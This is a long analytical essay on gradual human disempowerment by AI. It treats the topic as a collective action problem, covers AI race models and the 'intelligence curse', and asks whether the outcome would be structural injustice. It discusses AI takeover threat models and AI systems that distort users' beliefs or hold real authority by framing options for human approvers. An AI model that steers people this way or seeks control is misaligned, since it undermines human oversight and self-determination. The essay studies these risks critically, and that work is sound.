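Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for the milder version of their forecast, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence. In this scenario, people live well, perhaps on shares or government payments. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to decide which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence over the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before.

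In absolute disempowerment, the severe version, people struggle to meet basic needs. Companies running AI systems might outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing very expensive even while entertainment was almost free. Suppliers might also stop making things that only humans need.

Neither outcome follows from delegation alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. A hospital that lets AI schedule its operations has given up very little if it could return to human schedulers next month.

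### Two states deciding whether to delegate

Suppose that two equally powerful states each decide whether to hand most economic and military decisions to AI. Delegating makes a state more productive, which is worth 3 to it. A state that delegates alone also takes markets and power worth 4 from the other. But as soon as either state delegates, the people of both lose influence, because AI-run companies and forces in one country begin to set the terms for the other. The table shows the results for three sizes of that loss:

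| Loss of influence | Neither delegates | One delegates: its result | One delegates: the other's result | Both delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +5 | −6 | +1 |
| 5 | 0 | +2 | −9 | −2 |
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −12 | −5 |

If the loss is 2, both states gain by delegating, so there is no collective action failure. If the loss is 5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 2 instead of 0 by delegating when the other holds back, and −2 instead of −9 when the other delegates. Both therefore delegate and get −2 each, when they would have gotten 0 each by holding back.

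If the loss is 8, the two states face an assurance problem. Each now prefers to hold back if the other does, because holding back gives it 0 and delegating gives it −1. But if the other delegates, delegating too gives −5 and holding back gives −12. Each should therefore hold back only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the other will. With a loss of 14, 50% would be enough.

The assurance problem arises here because holding back does not protect a state from its rival's choice. If each state's loss of 8 stayed within its own borders, a state that held back alone would lose only the 4 that its rival took, rather than the 5 it would lose by following. It would hold back whatever the rival did.

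The first condition for a collective action failure, that nobody does well by cooperating alone, holds in every row. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition supports this, but it is only a forecast. The second condition, that everyone loses, holds in the lower two rows.

The third condition, that a better outcome is available, is the hardest to establish. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more a firm or country gains by evading it. If no agreement could hold, the loss would be more like a drought than like overgrazing, because herders can't save the grass from a drought by keeping fewer cattle.

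### What models of AI races add

Published models of AI races address the related question of whether rivals will rush to build powerful AI even though they know it could cause a disaster. In an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, and knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies' incentives to develop AI responsibly may already be too weak, and that competition could turn this into a collective action problem. A later model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), identifies conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose money by doing so.

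Others think that the parties mainly lack trust. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start by assuming, as advocates of racing often do, that the first state to build superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack the project before it was finished, a loss of control would be catastrophic, and whoever controlled the system could overpower the state's own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if it believed that the other would too. But a state without that belief may still go ahead. In their example, the United States builds the system because it thinks that building carries a 10% risk of losing control, while not building carries a 20% risk that China will build one.

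Which game the parties are playing depends on how bad the disaster would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, or pause to make their systems safe. They measure the cost of catastrophe against the value of a safe victory. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Their formulas then give three ranges:

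| Cost of catastrophe, if a safe victory is worth 1 | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race, although both would prefer a joint pause |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state would win nine times out of ten at equal speed, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see the danger as serious, and that this would move them towards a pause.

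*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed as they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the firms race. At moderate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high risk, racing is no longer stable. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace. If the risk is constant while they race, both would prefer to keep pace together once that risk exceeds about 5% a year. Each still needs a reason not to pull ahead, which is harder to provide if firms can hide what their newest systems can do.

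These results apply only partly to gradual disempowerment. In the models, decision-makers benefit from restraint because the disaster would harm them too. But a company's profits may rise throughout as it gradually replaces its staff and managers with AI, so the danger gives it no selfish reason to slow down. Checking an agreement would also be harder. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. Delegation happens inside ordinary offices, and nobody can count it the way the villagers Elinor Ostrom studied counted cows.

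### Slowing down only if others do

Leaders and employees of AI companies now describe their position in similar terms. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The next day, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the industry believes that no company can slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon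 Musk soon voiced support.

Governments have also treated a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. In November 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach human-level general AI first.

The companies' statements show that their leaders see a collective problem, but they don't show which kind. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, every party prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so a party can sincerely call for restraint while planning to break any unenforced agreement. A company's behavior after its rivals have slowed down would be better evidence. Some critics suspect another motive, because rules that slow everyone down could protect the leading firms from new competitors. The statements also concern the pace of AI development. A slower pace would give people more time to decide which jobs and offices to hand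 over to AI, but a company could support it and still sell AI to replace as many workers as possible.

### When those who decide are not those who lose

The payoff table treats each state as one player that bears the losses of all its people. In practice, a few officials or company directors decide, and many others lose their influence. Suppose the decision-makers expect to keep most of their power and put their loss at 2, while ordinary citizens put theirs at 8. If everyone shared equally in the economic gains, the decision-makers in both states would end at +1 and the citizens at −5. The decision-makers would then face no dilemma, and the citizens would have no part in the decision.

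Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty. A governing party that faces an election within four years may prefer a quick economic gain to its country's long-term interest. Company directors have even less reason to consider the public's loss. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, players deploy too early even when they take their own ruin into account, because neither considers the harm the disaster would do to the other.

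A defender of the collective action reading can reply that the decision-makers will lose in the end too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace managers' and politicians' judgement as well as their employees' work. They also cite English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. If owning AI companies protects people no better than owning land did, nearly everyone will eventually lose. But a director who retires in five years may never feel that loss, so it gives her little reason to hold back now. The defender also has to show that those who own and control AI would lose overall, and not just give up some power while growing much richer.

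### A loss that people do not notice

Relative disempowerment could be hard to see because the economy would be growing and people would still sign the documents. An AI system that chooses which options to present, and how to describe them, can hold the real authority while managers keep the formal right to approve (*Behavioural feasible set*, 2026). If people delegate only because they haven't noticed what they are losing, they are making a mistake, like herdsmen who haven't seen that the grass is thinning. They may need information more than an enforceable agreement.

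*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how this happens in daily life. The study, whose two lead authors were at Anthropic at the time, covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express their values. For example, some users asked Claude to write their messages to a romantic partner in full and apparently sent them unchanged.

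| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

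Severe cases are therefore rare, though 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The figures are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The study also looks only at single conversations with one company's assistant, so it misses anyone who regretted the advice later and didn't return to say so.

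Users rated the flagged conversations higher than average, even when they seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, which suggests that they had not noticed any harm. But when they had acted on the advice against their own values, they rated the conversations well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done.

These findings support the idea that people can lose control over part of their lives without noticing, but they do not show a collective action failure. A man who lets an AI system write his love letters bears most of the loss himself, and if he would regret it on reflection, he can stop without waiting for anyone else. Sharma and colleagues link the findings to the larger forecast by suggesting that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the results reflect human values less well. In that case, a writer who saw the problem might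 still have to use AI to keep her job. The study did not measure whether this is happening.

A dilemma can also follow an error. At first, firms and voters may not notice how much they have delegated. By the time they do, a firm that returned to human decisions would lose its customers, and the public might no longer have the votes, skills or bargaining power to impose a rule on everyone. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes such an outcome as rational for each institution and invisible until it is too late. Sahoo's simulations illustrate this outcome but are not evidence that it will happen. If it did, ignorance would first keep people from making an agreement while they still could, and the third condition would then fail because agreement was no longer possible.

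### People who would accept the outcome

Some people may see the loss and accept it. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that an AI-run state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Someone who has spent years dealing with dishonest officials could reasonably prefer such a state. In the payoff table, that person would put the loss of influence at 2 and end at +1, while a neighbour who values self-government would put it at 8 and end at −5. If many people are like the first person, the outcome is not a collective action failure for the whole population, because not everyone loses.

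Kulveit and colleagues would still call disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life fell. The contented citizen need not agree, because that is a claim about what is valuable. A better reply is that the loss may be permanent. The citizen can give up her own influence, but she would also be giving up her grandchildren's, and they might want it back. Her preference also counts for less if AI companions and advisers have encouraged it. Few people would knowingly choose absolute disempowerment, so the citizen's objection matters mainly for the milder outcome.

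### Conflict over delegation

People who disagree about whether they are losing may fight over it. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. He objects that in their forecast technology drives events and feedback only speeds up the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win protection against AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise.

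The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and explain why this might fail. They also argue that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. Jedlička himself admits that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. His examples suggest that resistance is likely, but they do not show that it would succeed.

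Even so, the criticism weakens the collective action reading. Jedlička imagines one bloc of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and another of people who have lost work or control over their lives. These blocs would want different things, much as coal companies and their opponents do in Aklin and Mildenberger's account of climate politics, rather than all wanting the same agreement and lacking only trust or enforcement. A treaty between governments might then fail because a powerful group at home opposed it, even if every government trusted the others.

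Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does and gives workers more protection, while China's government tightly controls how companies use it. These differences could eventually test the forecast. If countries that keep people in charge of important decisions lose markets and power to those that do not, that will support Kulveit and colleagues' account of competition. If they keep up, or do better because their people trust the institutions, then a country can hold back alone without losing out, and fear of rivals will not explain why a country still delegates too much.

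## AI disempowerment read as structural injustice

Philosophers and computer scientists have applied Iris Marion Young's theory to AI, but mostly to narrower harms than humanity's loss of influence. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft 2026), for example, examines benchmarks, the standard tests used to rank AI systems. A laboratory whose system tops a ranking gains prestige, citations and trust, which help it stay ahead, while smaller laboratories fall further behind. Each laboratory can defend seeking a high score, since anyone in its place would want one. Branford and Kraft call the result a structural injustice and, following Maeve McKeown, an avoidable one.

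That case has obvious winners, but gradual disempowerment may end without any. Nobody seems to have applied Young's theory to gradual disempowerment in print, so asking whether the outcome would be structural injustice means combining a theory and a forecast developed separately.

### What people could lose

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions are also useful for cases where people hand it over gradually.

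- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Power over others is not always illegitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they lack food, shelter or friends.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If one human dictator ruled the world with the help of AI, nearly everyone would lose their political influence, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be in charge.

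People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and govern their own planet, yet have no say in almost everything else that happens.

Bales also points out that one party can gain power without another losing it. If an AI system gains illegitimate power over people, they are worse off in that respect by definition. But power can also mean the ability to get things done, and several parties can gain that together. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while the patients become healthier. An argument that AI disempowers people therefore has to show how the growing power of AI systems or their owners takes something from others, for instance by pricing them out of land and energy.

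### Four possible outcomes

Whether disempowerment is unjust depends partly on who ends up with power. The table applies three views to four outcomes: Young's strict definition, which requires an advantaged group; Jonathan Wolff's looser reading, which accepts other reasons for calling a structural harm unjust; and the noncomparative view. An AI system has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake.

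| Outcome | Young's strict definition | Wolff's looser reading | Noncomparative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners or rulers keep control and everyone else loses it | Structural injustice | Structural injustice | Unjust if people lose something they are due |
| All humans lose influence and AI systems with moral standing gain it | Structural injustice if the systems dominate or deprive people | Structural injustice in those cases, and perhaps in others | Unjust if people lose basic rights, but perhaps not if they are merely outvoted |
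| All humans lose influence and the AI systems have no moral standing | Structural injustice only if the systems can dominate people | Structural injustice if there is another reason, such as a broken promise | Unjust if people fall below a decent minimum that others could have secured |
| People live comfortably but decide nothing | Structural injustice only if someone or something dominates them | Possibly structural injustice, because they are so vulnerable | Unjust if people are due a say in how they live |

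The case for structural injustice is strongest when owners or rulers keep control. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a mild version of this outcome as a richer, more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well on the income from AI, but people without much capital can no longer affect anything beyond their own social circle. Young's definition could apply even though nobody is poor. If the owners could stop the payments whenever they liked, everyone else would live at their mercy, however generous the owners were. If courts and a constitution protected the payments, everyone else would have a weaker complaint, because being less rich than someone else is neither domination nor deprivation.

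Suppose that all humans lose influence to AI systems that have moral standing. If the systems have wide opportunities and can take away the land and energy that people live on, they are an advantaged group under Young's definition, which does not require that group to be human. But losing influence to them would not always be unjust. Bales suggests that if humans shared a society with AI systems that had moral standing, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the control because they outnumbered humans. In a democracy of ten billion humans and ninety billion AI citizens, humans would have a tenth of the votes. They would have a complaint if the majority ignored their basic rights, but not simply because they kept losing elections. Bales adds that this would not make the outcome desirable for people still deciding whether to create such systems.

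Giving each AI system a vote would also be easy to abuse. A company could copy an obedient system a million times overnight and gain a million votes, which would put the owners back in control. The copies might have a complaint too, since their owner would be using their votes as its own.

Young's strict definition can apply even if the AI systems have no moral standing and their power therefore makes no one's life go better. The definition is met if the process enables others to dominate, whether or not they enjoy any opportunities. A company, for example, has no feelings but can still dominate its workers. On Philip Pettit's account, an agent dominates people if it has a power to interfere with them that they do not control. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses this account to argue that even a benevolent superintelligent AI would dominate people, who would be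 like the pets of kind owners.

Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports a reply by Professor Luck, a philosopher there, who argues that people would not be less free under an agent that gave them as much freedom as possible and could interfere only for the right reasons. This is unlikely to satisfy someone who shares Pettit's view, because people would still depend on the AI's judgement of which reasons were right.

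But gradual disempowerment may not produce any such ruler. Sahoo describes power passing to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". Thousands of separate systems might set prices, approve loans and assign hospital beds without any of them having power over people in general. This would be more like market pressure than rule by a master, and on Pettit's account there would be no domination. Young's strict definition would then not apply, even if people were starving.

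Bales gives a reason to expect neglect as well as control. An AI system has a motive to control people only if it is strong enough to do so but still needs their labour or is at risk from their interference. A far stronger system would gain little by ruling people, but might still take resources they need. Even for a system that did need human labour, trading with people might be safer and more efficient than forcing them.

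Wolff's looser reading could still count such neglect as structural injustice. For example, governments might persuade people to give up secure work in return for an income from taxes on AI, and then let the payments lapse. These people would be like the families in Wolff's example, who move to an area for its bus service and then lose it. On a noncomparative view, even if no one had promised them anything, they could complain of falling below a decent minimum if other people could have prevented it. David Estlund would still ask who had failed in a duty.

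An AI system without moral standing usually has people behind it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms, and the companies that develop them, already have unaccountable power over users and can influence elections. As long as the companies can redesign or switch off their algorithms, the users' complaint is against the companies. The systems themselves disempower humanity only when the companies lose control of them too.

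People who live comfortably but have no say in decisions are the hardest case. In Bales's terms, they are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Young's 1990 theory helps to explain why they may still have a complaint. As Branford and Kraft summarise it, the theory includes two main forms of injustice: oppression, which limits people's self-development, and domination, which excludes them from decisions and so undermines their self-determination. These people fit the description of domination. However, her strict 2011 definition would cover them only if some person or system held power over them.

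Wolff's reading depends on whether these people have suffered a significant harm or face a serious risk of one. People can live comfortably for decades and still face such a risk, as in a town below a dam that nobody can inspect or repair.

### Owners who no longer need the public

Drago and Laine explain how one group could keep control while everyone else lost it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer need. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse", in which countries that live off oil or minerals neglect their citizens.

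They expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to dismiss the ones they have, and then to replace managers from the bottom up. Eventually a board may conclude that AI would run the company better than its executives do. Each step raises the return on capital, because money can now buy results that once depended on finding talented people and persuading them to join. Such people are rare and hard to recognise, and money won't persuade some of them, but anyone who can pay for computing power can run another copy of an AI system.

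Oil states show that this outcome is possible but not inevitable. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare according to how they judge the threats to their own survival. Norway did better still, with a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an effective civil service when it found oil.

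The analogy between AI and oil is easy to overstate. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. Drago and Laine, by contrast, argue that AI could be worse than oil, because oil runs out and rulers still need people to extract it, guard it and run the government.

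They also suggest a way to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies to a similar degree, their governments would have less reason to invest in their residents. The degree of dependence is a useful indicator, but a high figure doesn't prove that a government neglects its people, as Norway shows.

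A government that needs nothing from its people also poses a problem for McKeown's explanation of why domination lasts. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she follows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg in saying that it lasts because the dominant group keeps benefiting. A landlord, for example, needs tenants because they pay the rent. If the owners of AI needed neither workers nor customers, they would stop benefiting from everyone else, yet the gap in power would be wider than ever. In this case too, being better placed than others matters more than profiting from them.

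### Who gains and who is left out

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which he blames on capitalism rather than AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses giving AI agents a legal form as companies with human owners, is less pessimistic. It points out that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But the returns could all go to a few people, and voting will help the rest only if governments still have the power and the will to redistribute.

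Forecasts of how advanced AI will affect wages vary, and they are based on models and guesses rather than measurements of AI's effect on pay so far. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the remaining human tasks. In another version of the model, some tasks resist automation, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Matthew Barnett, whose analysis they also cite, guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. One of his reasons is that people must earn enough to eat, whereas AI systems have no such minimum cost and can keep undercutting them.

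The effects may also differ greatly between and within countries. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, argue that many people in the Global South, their term for regions in a weak position in the world economy, could lose access to markets before any machine can do their jobs. For example, an AI system that approves loans might turn down a market trader who is paid in cash and keeps no digital records, because it cannot verify her income. Without a loan, she could not expand or open a business account, so she would still have no records the next time she applied. Insurers and large buyers might reject her for the same reason, even though her customers value her work as much as ever.

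Lechuga López and Lara describe this as a move from exploitation to exclusion. Colonial rulers needed the labour of the people they oppressed, but an automated economy might need only their land and minerals. They do not expect everyone in a country to lose equally, because rich people in poor countries have the capital and connections to stay included. They also describe a good outcome, in which cheap expert advice on medicine, farming or law reaches people who have never had it, and where someone lives stops mattering. They expect something in between, based on existing inequalities in infrastructure and institutions rather than measurements of AI's effect.

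AI already depends on disadvantaged workers. Branford and Kraft report that the people who write and label the data for AI systems often have low and unstable pay, work alone and suffer physical or psychological distress. National borders could make such disadvantages permanent. Drago and Laine point out that a country that paid its citizens an income from AI would probably not pay foreigners, and that rich countries would have less reason to admit immigrants once they no longer needed workers. Whether someone shared in the gains could then depend mainly on where they were born.

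### Gains and losses within one lifetime

The people who gain from AI early may also lose from it later. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that AI will make workers more productive at first and then replace them. Sharma and colleagues similarly expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI, and later with AI alone. An office worker who uses AI to outperform her colleagues may lose her job to it ten years later.

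Three people of the same age illustrate what this means for the advantage condition: a shareholder in an AI company, an office worker and the market trader. The figures measure how each fares relative to a world where firms and governments hand no decisions to AI. In the third decade the shareholder loses control too, and all three suffer equally.

| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | All three decades |
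|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | +6 | +9 | −10 | +5 |
| Office worker | +4 | −3 | −10 | −9 |
| Trader | −1 | −5 | −10 | −16 |

Over the whole period, the shareholder gains 5 and the trader loses 16. The third decade alone could suggest that the process favoured nobody, because all three people are harmed equally in it. Young's definition applies most clearly to the first two decades, when the process gives the shareholder wide opportunities and shuts the trader out. The shareholder's later loss does not cancel that injustice.

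Climate change allows less of this. In the example of the three generations and their coal, the people who gained were dead before the worst damage arrived, so nobody could tax them or bargain with them. Here the trader and the shareholder are alive together throughout. The shareholder also has a selfish reason to care about the third decade, which the first generation did not have. The next table adds up the figures for different stopping points:

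| When the process stops | Shareholder | Office worker | Trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one decade | +6 | +4 | −1 |
| After two decades | +15 | +1 | −6 |
| Never | +5 | −9 | −16 |

The shareholder, the office worker and the trader would all rather stop the process after two decades than go on. If they go on anyway because each would lose by stopping alone, the third decade is a collective action failure. But they disagree about the best time to stop. The shareholder would stop after two decades, the office worker after one, and the trader would prefer that the process had never started.

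The disagreement matters more if people lose the ability to stop the process early. Suppose the last chance to stop comes after one decade. The shareholder would narrowly prefer to stop, since he would end at +6 by stopping and +5 by carrying on. If the second decade were worth 11 to him instead of 9, he would end at +7 by carrying on, and would prefer the path that eventually ruins everyone.

The example assumes that the process takes about thirty years. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, when a person who was 20 in 2025 will be 40. But he thinks it about as likely that this will happen between 2045 and 2125, when many of the people who gained early will be dead. The slower the process, the more it resembles climate change.

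### Who could still prevent it

Gradual disempowerment is foreseeable, since researchers have been publishing detailed warnings about it. Governments can still tax AI companies, decide which public decisions to automate, and spread ownership more widely. In McKeown's typology, the injustice is therefore avoidable for now, at least where owners or rulers would benefit.

Some of this injustice may even be deliberate. Drago and Laine reported in 2025 that OpenAI was changing its corporate structure to remove limits on how much profit from advanced AI it could keep. The original structure was supposed to distribute profits above a certain level to the world. A company that gives up such a plan wants more of the profit, but it need not want anyone else to lose their influence. It is unclear whether McKeown's deliberate type includes people who pursue a benefit and merely accept the injustice as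 a side effect. Bufacchi complains that McKeown's account leaves intention under-analysed, and whether this case counts as deliberate depends largely on what intention means.

The power to prevent the outcome could shrink. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. A government that already depended on AI companies might never pass such a tax. Sahoo describes a similar decline in public institutions, during which citizens may keep the right to vote. Officials come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, which makes them less able to challenge the AI's decisions and gives officials another reason to delegate.

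At the end of this decline, nobody could remedy the injustice, which fits McKeown's pure type. But a pure injustice must also be unforeseeable, and people would have predicted this one for decades. McKeown's typology has no obvious place for an injustice that people predicted, could once have prevented and can no longer undo.

Ministers and directors who gave away the power to reverse course would be answerable for what followed, even though they had become powerless. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash even if he was too drunk to brake, because he could have decided not to drink. The grandchildren of those ministers and directors would not be answerable, since they would inherit the arrangement without ever having had the power to change it, and for them it would be close to a pure structural injustice.

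### Whether the charge of injustice gets in the way

Someone who wants to prevent the outcome might still object to calling it an injustice. If nearly everyone will be ruined, the urgent task is to agree on limits, and accusations make that harder. Company directors and governments who expect to be blamed will hire lawyers, hide what they know and stay away from the negotiations. The blame may also fall on the wrong people. An office worker whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies is both a beneficiary and a victim, and she can do little about either. And if competition drives firms to delegate, replacing their directors will change nothing.

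This is a serious objection to looking for villains, but Young meant her idea of responsibility without blame to avoid doing that. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends Young's approach but admits a difficulty: blame is a poor fit for harms without an identifiable perpetrator, yet it is intolerable that nobody should answer for them. A company that had lied to regulators about its systems would be an identifiable perpetrator, and an agreement that required everyone to overlook the lie would be hard to trust.

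The better reply is that unequal power may be preventing agreement. In the example, the trader and the shareholder are divided because they want to stop at different times, not because they distrust each other, and the process will continue for as long as the shareholder decides. McKeown's use of Wartenberg suggests that the trader would need options like those tenants have against a landlord. Tenants can try to win over the people who back up his power, organise against him as a trade union does against an employer, or find another source of what he provides, such as public housing.

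AI would weaken some of these methods more than others. A strike has little force against a company that no longer needs workers, so people who rely on organising have to do it while companies still need them. An alternative source of income could last longer. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and later to give each person AI that works for them alone, so people would still have something to bargain with. Public ownership of AI companies might serve the same purpose, provided the public could control the government.

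The reply works less well between countries. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI heavily to pay everyone an income might fall behind states that did not. A country that shared power fairly among its citizens could still feel forced to delegate more decisions to AI because of a rival that did not share power at all. It would then need an agreement with that rival, and accusing the rival's leaders of injustice might not help it get one.

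But an agreement that ignored the injustice could be a bad one. If people like the shareholder negotiated for every country, they might well agree to stop after two decades. That would prevent the shared ruin and leave the shareholder 15 ahead. The trader would be 10 better off than if the process had never stopped, but 6 worse off than if it had never begun, and the agreement might make her position permanent.
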